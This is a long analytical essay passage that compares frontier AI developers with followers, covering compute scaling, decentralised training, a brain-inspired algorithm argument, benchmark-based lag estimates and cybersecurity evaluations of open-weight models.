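The evidence for scale dependence is also limited. Ho notes that the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions concern runs about 100,000 times larger. Writing in February 2026, he also thought that better training data explained much of the recent progress, since models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A study of pretraining from 2019 to 2025, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, supports this view, although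 it was also small. If data is the main source of progress, followers can catch up by buying, filtering or generating better data, unless the leaders keep the best data to themselves.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the result. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because the field was scaling up and they were looking for such methods. In that case, researchers with less compute might find methods that suit smaller runs.

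The broadest evidence comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. But among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on a difficult exam-style test fell 50-fold in about two years. This is strong evidence that followers can reach old levels of performance with much less compute, but can't take the lead that way. However, the evidence relies mainly on one test, and the data end before reinforcement learning became such a large part of training.

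### Whether diminishing returns make models converge

A more ambitious argument holds that even developers with tiny budgets will eventually come close to the leaders. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader that spends more every year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. They measure both by their loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. The gap between them after t years is:

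ΔL = A[(g_a g_h)^t C₀]^(−α) − A[(g_i g_a g_h)^t C₀]^(−α)

C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start. The annual growth factors are 2.8 for algorithms (g_a), 1.4 for hardware (g_h) and about 3.6 for the leader's investment (g_i). A is a constant, and α, about 0.155, sets how quickly loss falls as compute grows. At that value, ten times as much compute removes only about 30% of the loss that training can still remove.

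Both terms in the formula shrink towards zero, so the difference between them must eventually shrink too. With these figures, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. With an older estimate of α, the gap peaks after about ten years.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their argument. Two models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in ability, because only a small share of text requires, say, arithmetic. Reinforcement learning can teach a model things that human text doesn't contain, so models may keep improving even after they predict text almost perfectly. In their data, the gap between the best model and the best cheap one narrowed quickly, but the gap between the best model and models of a fixed size stayed the same or grew.

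A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues qualified the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute, C (more slowly than log log C).

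The length of the tasks a model can complete is one measure without an obvious limit. If a model fails at each step of a task with probability ε, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Raising the share of steps it gets right from 99% to 99.9% therefore increases that length tenfold, from about 69 steps to about 690.

Which measure matters depends on the use. A chess program on a phone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat human players. Similarly, once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, most of the harm may already be possible, however much better the leading model is. But a company that wants AI to run long projects without supervision will keep paying for the best model.

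Neither paper shows that followers will catch up within months. In the original model, the gap grows for years before it shrinks, and closing it takes decades. But a "meek" developer has a fixed budget of $1,000, while the companies close behind today's leaders spend more every year, so they can follow much sooner. The leaders' spending may also grow more slowly if their revenue doesn't keep up, which would narrow the gap.

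### The record of newcomers

The idea that leading companies can't keep others out became popular in May 2023, when the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Hobbyists had obtained the weights of Meta's LLaMA model two months earlier. The engineer thought they were doing for $100 what Google struggled to do for $10 million, and would soon close the gap in quality. More than three years later, Google is still one of the three leaders, and the developers closest behind them are well-funded companies.

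DeepSeek, founded in 2023, is the strongest example of a developer catching up quickly. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, a comparable open-weight model, in January 2025. DeepSeek then seems to have lost some ground, though the scores are too uncertain to be sure. Its ECI score rose by about 4 points between the updated R1 in May and V3.2 in December, while the frontier was rising by about 7 points every six months.

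Moonshot, also founded in 2023, and the older Z.ai have roughly kept pace with the frontier:

| Developer | Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 141 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | February 2026 | 147 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 152 |

In April, Moonshot and Z.ai were at about the level that OpenAI had reached with GPT-5 the previous August. By that April, OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which scored 158. In September, its GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Moonshot and Z.ai had shown that they could follow repeatedly, which is less likely to be luck than a single success.

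More compute hasn't always helped a follower. Alibaba probably trained Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, with about three times the compute of its July Qwen3 model. The bigger model scored 145, slightly below the July model's 146.

xAI is a more expensive example. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 matched the ECI score of OpenAI's o3, which had come out in April. Even with the huge data centre of its owner, SpaceX, it still trails the leaders. In November 2026, Musk said that its next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as the International Business Times UK reported. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months.

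Money and experienced staff don't quickly produce a frontier model either. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised about $2 billion that summer. The company's first product, released in October 2025, was a service for fine-tuning other developers' open-weight models. Amazon, which has far more money and its own cloud business, had been releasing its Nova models for two years before it released Ergo.

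Like Xiaomi and Amazon, the other successful newcomers had plenty of money. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek, Alibaba invested in Moonshot, and Musk could raise billions for xAI. Their success is weak evidence of what a small group without that kind of money could do.

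## The case that a small group could get there by another route

The newcomers that have come close to the leaders all train large language models (LLMs) on big clusters of chips, so they needed a lot of money. A small group could avoid most of that cost if it found a learning method that needs far less compute. It could also train the usual kind of model on computers that other people lend it over the internet.

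### The brain as an existence proof

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that LLMs will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI). He uses the term for AI that could, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. He reasons that since people can do this, some algorithm can too, and he expects someone to find it eventually.

His evidence is the human brain, which runs on roughly 20 watts, while the chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 needed up to about 1.4 megawatts. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building a brain must also fit in the genome, which is small. Yet people with essentially one brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes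 that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which AI researchers haven't found yet.

He thinks LLMs lack this core because they get nearly all their ability from imitating human text. Imitation works quickly, but he expects it to stop working near the limits of what people already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He doubts that an LLM trained without any grammatical text would do the same.

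The brain is proof that a general learner can run on very little power, but not that anyone will soon work out how it does so. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of the cortex, and Byrnes himself points out that decades of work and billions of dollars haven't produced one that works as AI.

### How much compute it might take

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimates the brain's computing power from the signals that pass through its synapses, the connections between nerve cells:

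10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 FLOP per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, can perform 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with this card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, once researchers have had a few years to make the algorithm efficient.

Training takes longer. A person needs about 20 years to become a competent engineer, which at the upper figure comes to:

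20 years × (3.2 × 10⁷ seconds per year) × (10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP

GPT-4 took more than 300 times as much. Byrnes later guessed an even lower figure, a thousandth of what developers used for LLMs in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten of the chips DeepSeek used for V3 could do that much computation in about ten weeks for $33,000, at the speed and rental price for V3.

These figures could easily be far too low. Byrnes started from a report by Joe Carlsmith that allows for ten times as many signals and up to 100 FLOP for each, which would make the upper figure a thousand times higher. He also raised his estimate of the brain's storage from 10 to 100 gigabytes, more than the card's memory holds, after a reader reminded him that some people have memorised thousands of books. He has no good explanation for why training a person takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year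 of that person's work, when the same ratio for LLMs may be several hundred million.

His biggest worry about the estimate is that researchers will miss one of the brain's tricks and make up for it with more computing power, which would again give the advantage to the companies with the most chips.

### Why Byrnes expects it to spread fast

Byrnes expects the new algorithm to look unimportant until it is almost finished, because LLMs can already do so much that few people would notice a half-working alternative. Once it clearly matters, he thinks it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of work, which might mean two years at most, to reach superintelligence, AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He compares this fast progress to that of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games without human examples. Getting such a program to the level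 of a skilled player was hard, but getting it far beyond that took little extra work.

Researchers who look for new algorithms usually publish their small experiments, and anyone could afford to repeat a cheap training run. Byrnes therefore expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations will be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known. But he also thinks the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If so, a small group could build the first one, and few others would get the chance to build their own.

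Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees in a comment on the essay. He expects researchers to find a weaker and less efficient version first, which would work best on a huge cluster. He thinks someone with far more chips will have automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He estimates that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to get from skilled human play to far beyond the best human. Another commenter adds that evolution works in small steps, each useful by itself, so the brain may depend on twenty separate discoveries rather than one.

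Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about whether half of the algorithm would be useful. Byrnes thinks it would do nothing that LLMs can't already do, so nobody would spend much on it. Greenblatt thinks developers would combine it with LLMs and profit from it early. Chess and Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability, which favours Greenblatt. Byrnes, however, would compare the older programs to LLMs and AlphaGo to the new method.

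### Companies that have bet on other methods

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is the best-known researcher to leave LLMs behind. He quit as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025. His company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers LLMs a dead end. He is instead building world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change, such as what happens when a robot pushes a cup.

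The results so far are mixed. Papers from LeCun's circle in May showed that current models of this kind are still brittle, according to Tech Times. In October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported that a small model with good data formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*). LeCun also worked with colleagues at New York University on a world model that adapts while it plans, for example when an object is lighter than expected (NYU CDS, *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training*). Learning on the job like this is one of the abilities Byrnes thinks a new algorithm must have.

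None of this shows a system doing the general work, such as programming, that people use frontier models for. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that AMI was still in a "research and building phase" in September. AMI also isn't a test of what a group without money can do, since its $1.03 billion is about a quarter of what Anthropic spent on research and training compute in 2025.

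Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs has built Atlas, a model that can reconstruct a real scene in 3D from a few photographs and generate up to a minute of video. Louis Castricato, one of the entrepreneurs in AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), also came to feel that LLM research was leading him to a dead end. But even if the skeptics are right about LLMs, the replacement may be just as expensive. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer whose performance improves with more training compute.

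### Why the leading companies might get there first

Google produced the transformer and OpenAI the first reasoning models, and other well-funded developers soon adopted both. Byrnes can cite deep learning, the basis of all these systems, as a counterexample. It was a neglected field until 2012, though no company was spending billions on AI then.

The leading companies also already have the chips, so they could give a new method enough compute almost immediately. By contrast, developers spent most of the five years between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, according to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026).

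The same post estimates how soon a new method might come, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If the last comparable advance came T years ago, the chance of waiting more than another t years is:

T / (T + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of something equally important within nine years and a 25% chance within three. The only fact about AI it uses is the date of the last advance, but its estimate is not far from Byrnes's 2025 guess of 5 to 25 years.

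Small groups might also fail to recognise a good method when they find it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM was much smaller in small training runs. A university might therefore overlook a method that a rich company would pursue after testing it at several sizes.

Byrnes draws a different lesson from the history of LLMs in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that, apart from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. Researchers therefore seem to find most of a method's gains fairly quickly, and might do so with a new method too, though he doesn't consider the comparison with LLMs very strong evidence.

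AI agents could also find the new algorithm before people do. AI systems have already helped solve some optimisation problems in AI research, although it is hard to tell how much they added to the human work. Byrnes, however, expected in 2025 that LLMs would remain ordinary research tools, like search engines. The leading companies can search for new algorithms on the largest scale because they have the strongest models and the most chips to run them on. But outsiders can pay to use released models, and if the algorithm really needs little compute, they can afford to test the ideas those models produce.

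If a large company overtook a small group, that might not matter much for safety. Byrnes argues that if the small group had an AI that could design a pandemic, the danger would depend mainly on what that AI could do, even if the large company had a better one.

### Training over the internet

A group that sticks with LLMs needs a great deal of compute, but the chips don't all have to be in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading them out. In distributed training, one company coordinates several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers and a central organisation doesn't have to be in charge, although no project has yet fully achieved this.

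The main obstacle is communication. Usually, each machine or site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and they combine their adjustments after every batch to keep the copies identical. Chips inside a data centre do this several times a second, as the news site Transformer explains in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower, according to Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms*.

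Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives an example based on DeepSeek-V3. Each participant has to send and receive a 32-bit number for each of the model's 671 billion parameters. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange takes:

2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 8 days

V3 needed about 235,000 of these exchanges, which would take more than 5,000 years.

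DiLoCo, a 2023 training method, lets each participant train alone for up to 500 steps before sharing the total change to the model. That would cut the 5,000 years to about 11, with only a small loss of quality. Also sending the changes as 4-bit numbers would cut the time to 16 months, and then sending only the most important quarter of them would cut it to four months. Nobody has combined all these methods in such a large run, and the losses add up. Going from one participant to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single data centre.

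Home computers also can't hold a large model, so Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training, gives each machine only part of the model. It has trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on volunteers' machines.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across machines because they can spend most of their time producing attempts separately, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to try to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, which resulted in INTELLECT-2. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from.

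The largest decentralised pretraining runs by December 2025 were Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters), Pluralis's Protocol Model (8 billion) and Nous Research's Consilience (40 billion). At that time, Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model. The table compares these runs with others and with two hypothetical networks.

| Training run | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for AGI with a new algorithm | 2 × 10²² |
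| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² |
| Largest decentralised runs by December 2025 | up to 6 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 days of Folding@home at its peak | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| A network as valuable as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10²⁷ |

Decentralised runs were about a thousand times smaller than the largest frontier runs. INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on the ECI, far below GPT-4's 126. But decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up after about five and a half years.

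Epoch AI doubts that they will meet this decade, because the organisers would have to attract so many computers. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak, it had enough raw computing power for a training run the size of GPT-4's, though Kryś and colleagues caution that its figures don't translate directly to AI training. Bitcoin shows that people will connect far more hardware when they are paid for it.

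Large companies can use the same methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how one company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites, though Epoch expects companies to build bigger single sites first. Better methods for training over long distances could therefore help the leading companies at least as much as they help small groups.

### What this would mean for oversight

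Oversight based on large data centres works best when few developers can afford to build frontier models, the compute they use indicates how capable the models are, and their data centres are hard to hide. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) calls this the "Big Compute" paradigm.

An algorithm like the one Byrnes expects would undermine all of this. Governments would have little chance of noticing ten rented chips, and Byrnes thinks knowing where the giant data centres are would help only a little. If Greenblatt is right, though, the first dangerous version would still need a huge cluster, and governments watching those clusters could have a year or more of warning.

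Decentralised training needs at least as much compute as ordinary training, so it would leave the link between compute and capability mostly intact. But the compute would be harder to find and shut down. A developer could also split a run among several cloud providers to stay below a legal threshold. INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged updates only about every 38 minutes, so a provider might not recognise the traffic as part of a training run.

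### What would make either route more likely

The best evidence for a new algorithm that needs little compute would be a small team's system that learned unfamiliar jobs from little data and improved faster than transformers as it grew. A long stall in LLM progress would also make Byrnes's view more plausible. An LLM that built a billion-dollar company without human help would refute his claim that LLMs can't do such things. The lack of an impressive rival to LLMs so far counts only slightly against him, because he expects the new algorithm to look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds.

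Decentralised training will be easier to judge, since its organisers usually publish their results. A run above 10²⁵ FLOP over ordinary internet connections would show that the method can work at a large scale if it produced a model as good as one trained with the same compute in a data centre. If decentralised runs started to grow more slowly than frontier runs, they would never catch up.

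## How far behind the other developers are

Published estimates of how far followers trail leaders range from about two to ten months. People tend to cite the long estimates if they expect a few companies to stay ahead, and the short ones if they expect others to follow quickly. Nearly all the estimates measure the capability lag, the time since a leader first reached a follower's current level. To calculate it, researchers need a way to compare models that were evaluated on different tests.

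### From test scores to months

The usual method, item response theory, comes from school exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. In the simplest version, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model's chance of solving a task, p, is 50% when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A fixed difference in ability multiplies the odds of success, p / (1 − p), by the same factor on every task. Researchers record which models solved which tasks, then compute the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results.

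The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, used this method to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results in May. On its scale, 400 extra points mean about ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 therefore had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. If V4 Pro solved a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 61% of the time. If V4 Pro solved it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 99% of the time, so two models that differ widely in ability can get similar scores on an easy test.

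To convert the gap from points into months, CAISI looked for the American model that V4 Pro most resembled. This was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

The lag of eight months is an average over very different results:

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
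| Software engineering | PortBench (private) | 78% | 44% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |

CAISI weighted the five domains equally. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have one test each, so those two tests account for two-fifths of the weight, and V4 Pro did badly on both. Weighting every test equally would probably have given a shorter lag. On the other hand, the mathematics tests were too easy to separate the two models. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from only part of the test.

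### The published estimates

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses a similar formula for whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it. Open-weight models lagged by four months on average. An Epoch AI analysis from October 2025 had found a lag of three months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have lagged American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Every model at the top of the index in that period was American.

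A study posted on an internet forum in spring 2026 used a simpler method on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measured the time from when a closed model first crossed a threshold, such as 40% or 45%, to when an open-weight model did. The lag was much longer on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, than on public ones.

Raschka gives the most recent figures. He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first closed model that scored at least as high on his long-run scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index.

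| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight model and best model overall, since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Around January 2026 | Best Chinese and best American model, since 2023 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight model and best model overall, in 2026 | 4 months |
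| Forum study | Spring 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Forum study | Spring 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo and closed models | 175 days at release |

### Why the estimates differ

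Using the same index, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were three months behind the frontier and Chinese models seven months behind. The estimates differ partly because the open-weight group included Meta's Llama models, which were ahead of the Chinese ones in the early years. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI repeated the calculation many times on resampled test scores. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the repetitions, so a model that was probably still slightly worse could count. If Epoch AI had required a higher score, the estimated lag would have been six months instead of four.

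The choice of tests can make an even bigger difference, as it did for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) puts the model 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. At the time, tests of AI agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips and beat every other model at building web pages. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

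Each of those estimates is a range because Kimi K3 scored between two of the leaders' models, and the lag depends on which of the two is the starting point. Raschka starts from the better model, which gives the shorter lag.

Developers can make the lag look shorter by choosing which results to publish. According to the tests in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about as good as models released two months earlier. CAISI, which committed to its tests before seeing the results, found a lag of eight months for the same model. Moonshot published results from 35 tests of Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. None of the tests covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 on a test of finding software flaws, but SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that it did worse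 than Western models on other security and coding tests.

Public tests can also be contaminated, either because their questions end up in a model's training data or because a developer trains on tasks that closely resemble them. The model's score then rises more than its ability to do unfamiliar work. Epoch AI thinks followers probably do more of this than leaders, and warns that its estimate may therefore be too low. The results of the forum study and CAISI fit that explanation. V4 Pro did far worse than GPT-5.5 on both tests whose questions CAISI could keep out of training data.

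Private tests can also be unfair to followers. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of these companies set the models up badly. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro itself on rented chips, and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. Leaders may also have seen some of the "private" questions, since OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath. The private tests are still probably the better guide to new kinds of work, and they suggest a lag closer to eight months than four.

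Finally, the lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model hadn't changed. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better. Raschka's release-day figures therefore show followers' lags at their shortest, while Epoch AI's averages include the time between releases.

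The gap also depends on which release is counted. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot had offered the model through its own service since 23 October. Moonshot was only about 52 days behind on that date, but people who wanted to download the model had to wait another 12 days.

### The lag in cybersecurity

Researchers measure cyber ability separately because defenders want to know how long they have before attackers can use the same tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short tasks that each need one skill and on long simulated attacks against a whole network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier on the short tasks and a model released almost seven months earlier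 on the long ones. In 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The tests also don't show whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the technical skill or because it can't follow a long plan. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The same month, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results for a simulated attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours:

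| Model | Average step reached | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 out of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 out of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier, but still far behind the leaders. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-protected targets. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks.

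By October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's separate index for cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The Decoder reported on a Lyptus Research study that found a similar lag of 5.7 months. The study measured tasks by how long a human would need to complete them. The length of task that the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best models could.

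These comparisons don't account for price. A full run of AISI's network test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. About 70 attempts with V4 Pro therefore cost as much as one with Opus. The extra attempts would help only on tasks that V4 Pro sometimes solves.

The lag can also reflect what a developer chose to release. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit software flaws before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the model's cyber scores may understate what Moonshot can build.

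### How long until followers reach today's frontier

All the lags so far look backwards. Governments and companies that are preparing for a new capability usually need the forward-looking lag, the time a follower will take to reach the level the leader has now. If both sides improve steadily, the two lags are:

backward-looking lag = score gap ÷ leader's gain per year

forward-looking lag = score gap ÷ follower's gain per year

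In early 2026, the average gap on the ECI was 8 points. The frontier was rising by about 14 points a year, so the lag, measured back to when the frontier was 8 points lower, was about seven months. Epoch AI's estimate is shorter, at four months, because it uses a lenient rule for catching up that this steady-trend calculation leaves out. A follower also gaining 14 points a year would need seven months to reach the leader's current level. A follower gaining only 10 would need almost ten months.

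A sudden advance by a leader lengthens only the forward-looking lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 93 days behind on 3 December even if Anthropic had never released Claude Fable 5.2, because that figure depends only on when a leader first reached Kimi's score. But Fable 5.2 left followers much further behind in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the ECI. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That eight-point increase was as large as the average gap between open-weight and closed models in the spring.

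*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* made a forecast in July 2026 that can now be roughly checked. It estimated when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and gave only to selected organisations because of its cyber abilities. The forecast extended the trends of Chinese models to an ECI score of 161, the paper's estimate for Mythos Preview.

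| Trend | Central date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |
| Moonshot alone | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai alone | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |

Progress since then looks somewhat faster than the forecast. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5 on the scale Raschka uses, and Fable 5's ECI score of 160 is almost the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and three days before the start of the forecast's range. But the forecast was about the ECI, and Kimi K3 had looked several months closer to the frontier on an Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI. Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore still score below 161 on the ECI.

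In cybersecurity, a Chinese model may have caught up even sooner. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic on 29 September that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They meant GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had launched by mid-August, little more than four months after Mythos Preview was announced. This was surprisingly fast, because Epoch AI had found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. However, similar abilities need not mean equal scores, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Barry's lag of six to seven months doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview or only the models just before it, because counting back from October gives about April, around when Mythos Preview was announced.

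Even if Chinese developers have reached 161, the frontier has since risen another 13 points. Gaining those points would take another eleven months at the rate the forecast assumed for Moonshot, 13.8 points a year.

### Models the leaders have not released

Public comparisons start the clock when a leader releases a model, but its staff may have been using the model for months. Followers may hold models back too, so the real lag between companies is:

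real lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

The gap measured from public releases is therefore a lower bound if leaders wait longer than followers to release their models. They probably do, since leading American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that this testing alone could add a month to the gap.

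A developer's lead can be months longer when measured from internal use rather than public release. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, but the public did not get a comparable model until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 105 days later. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 148 days after Fable 5 came out, and 253 days, or more than eight months, after Anthropic's employees first had access to a model at about Fable 5's level.

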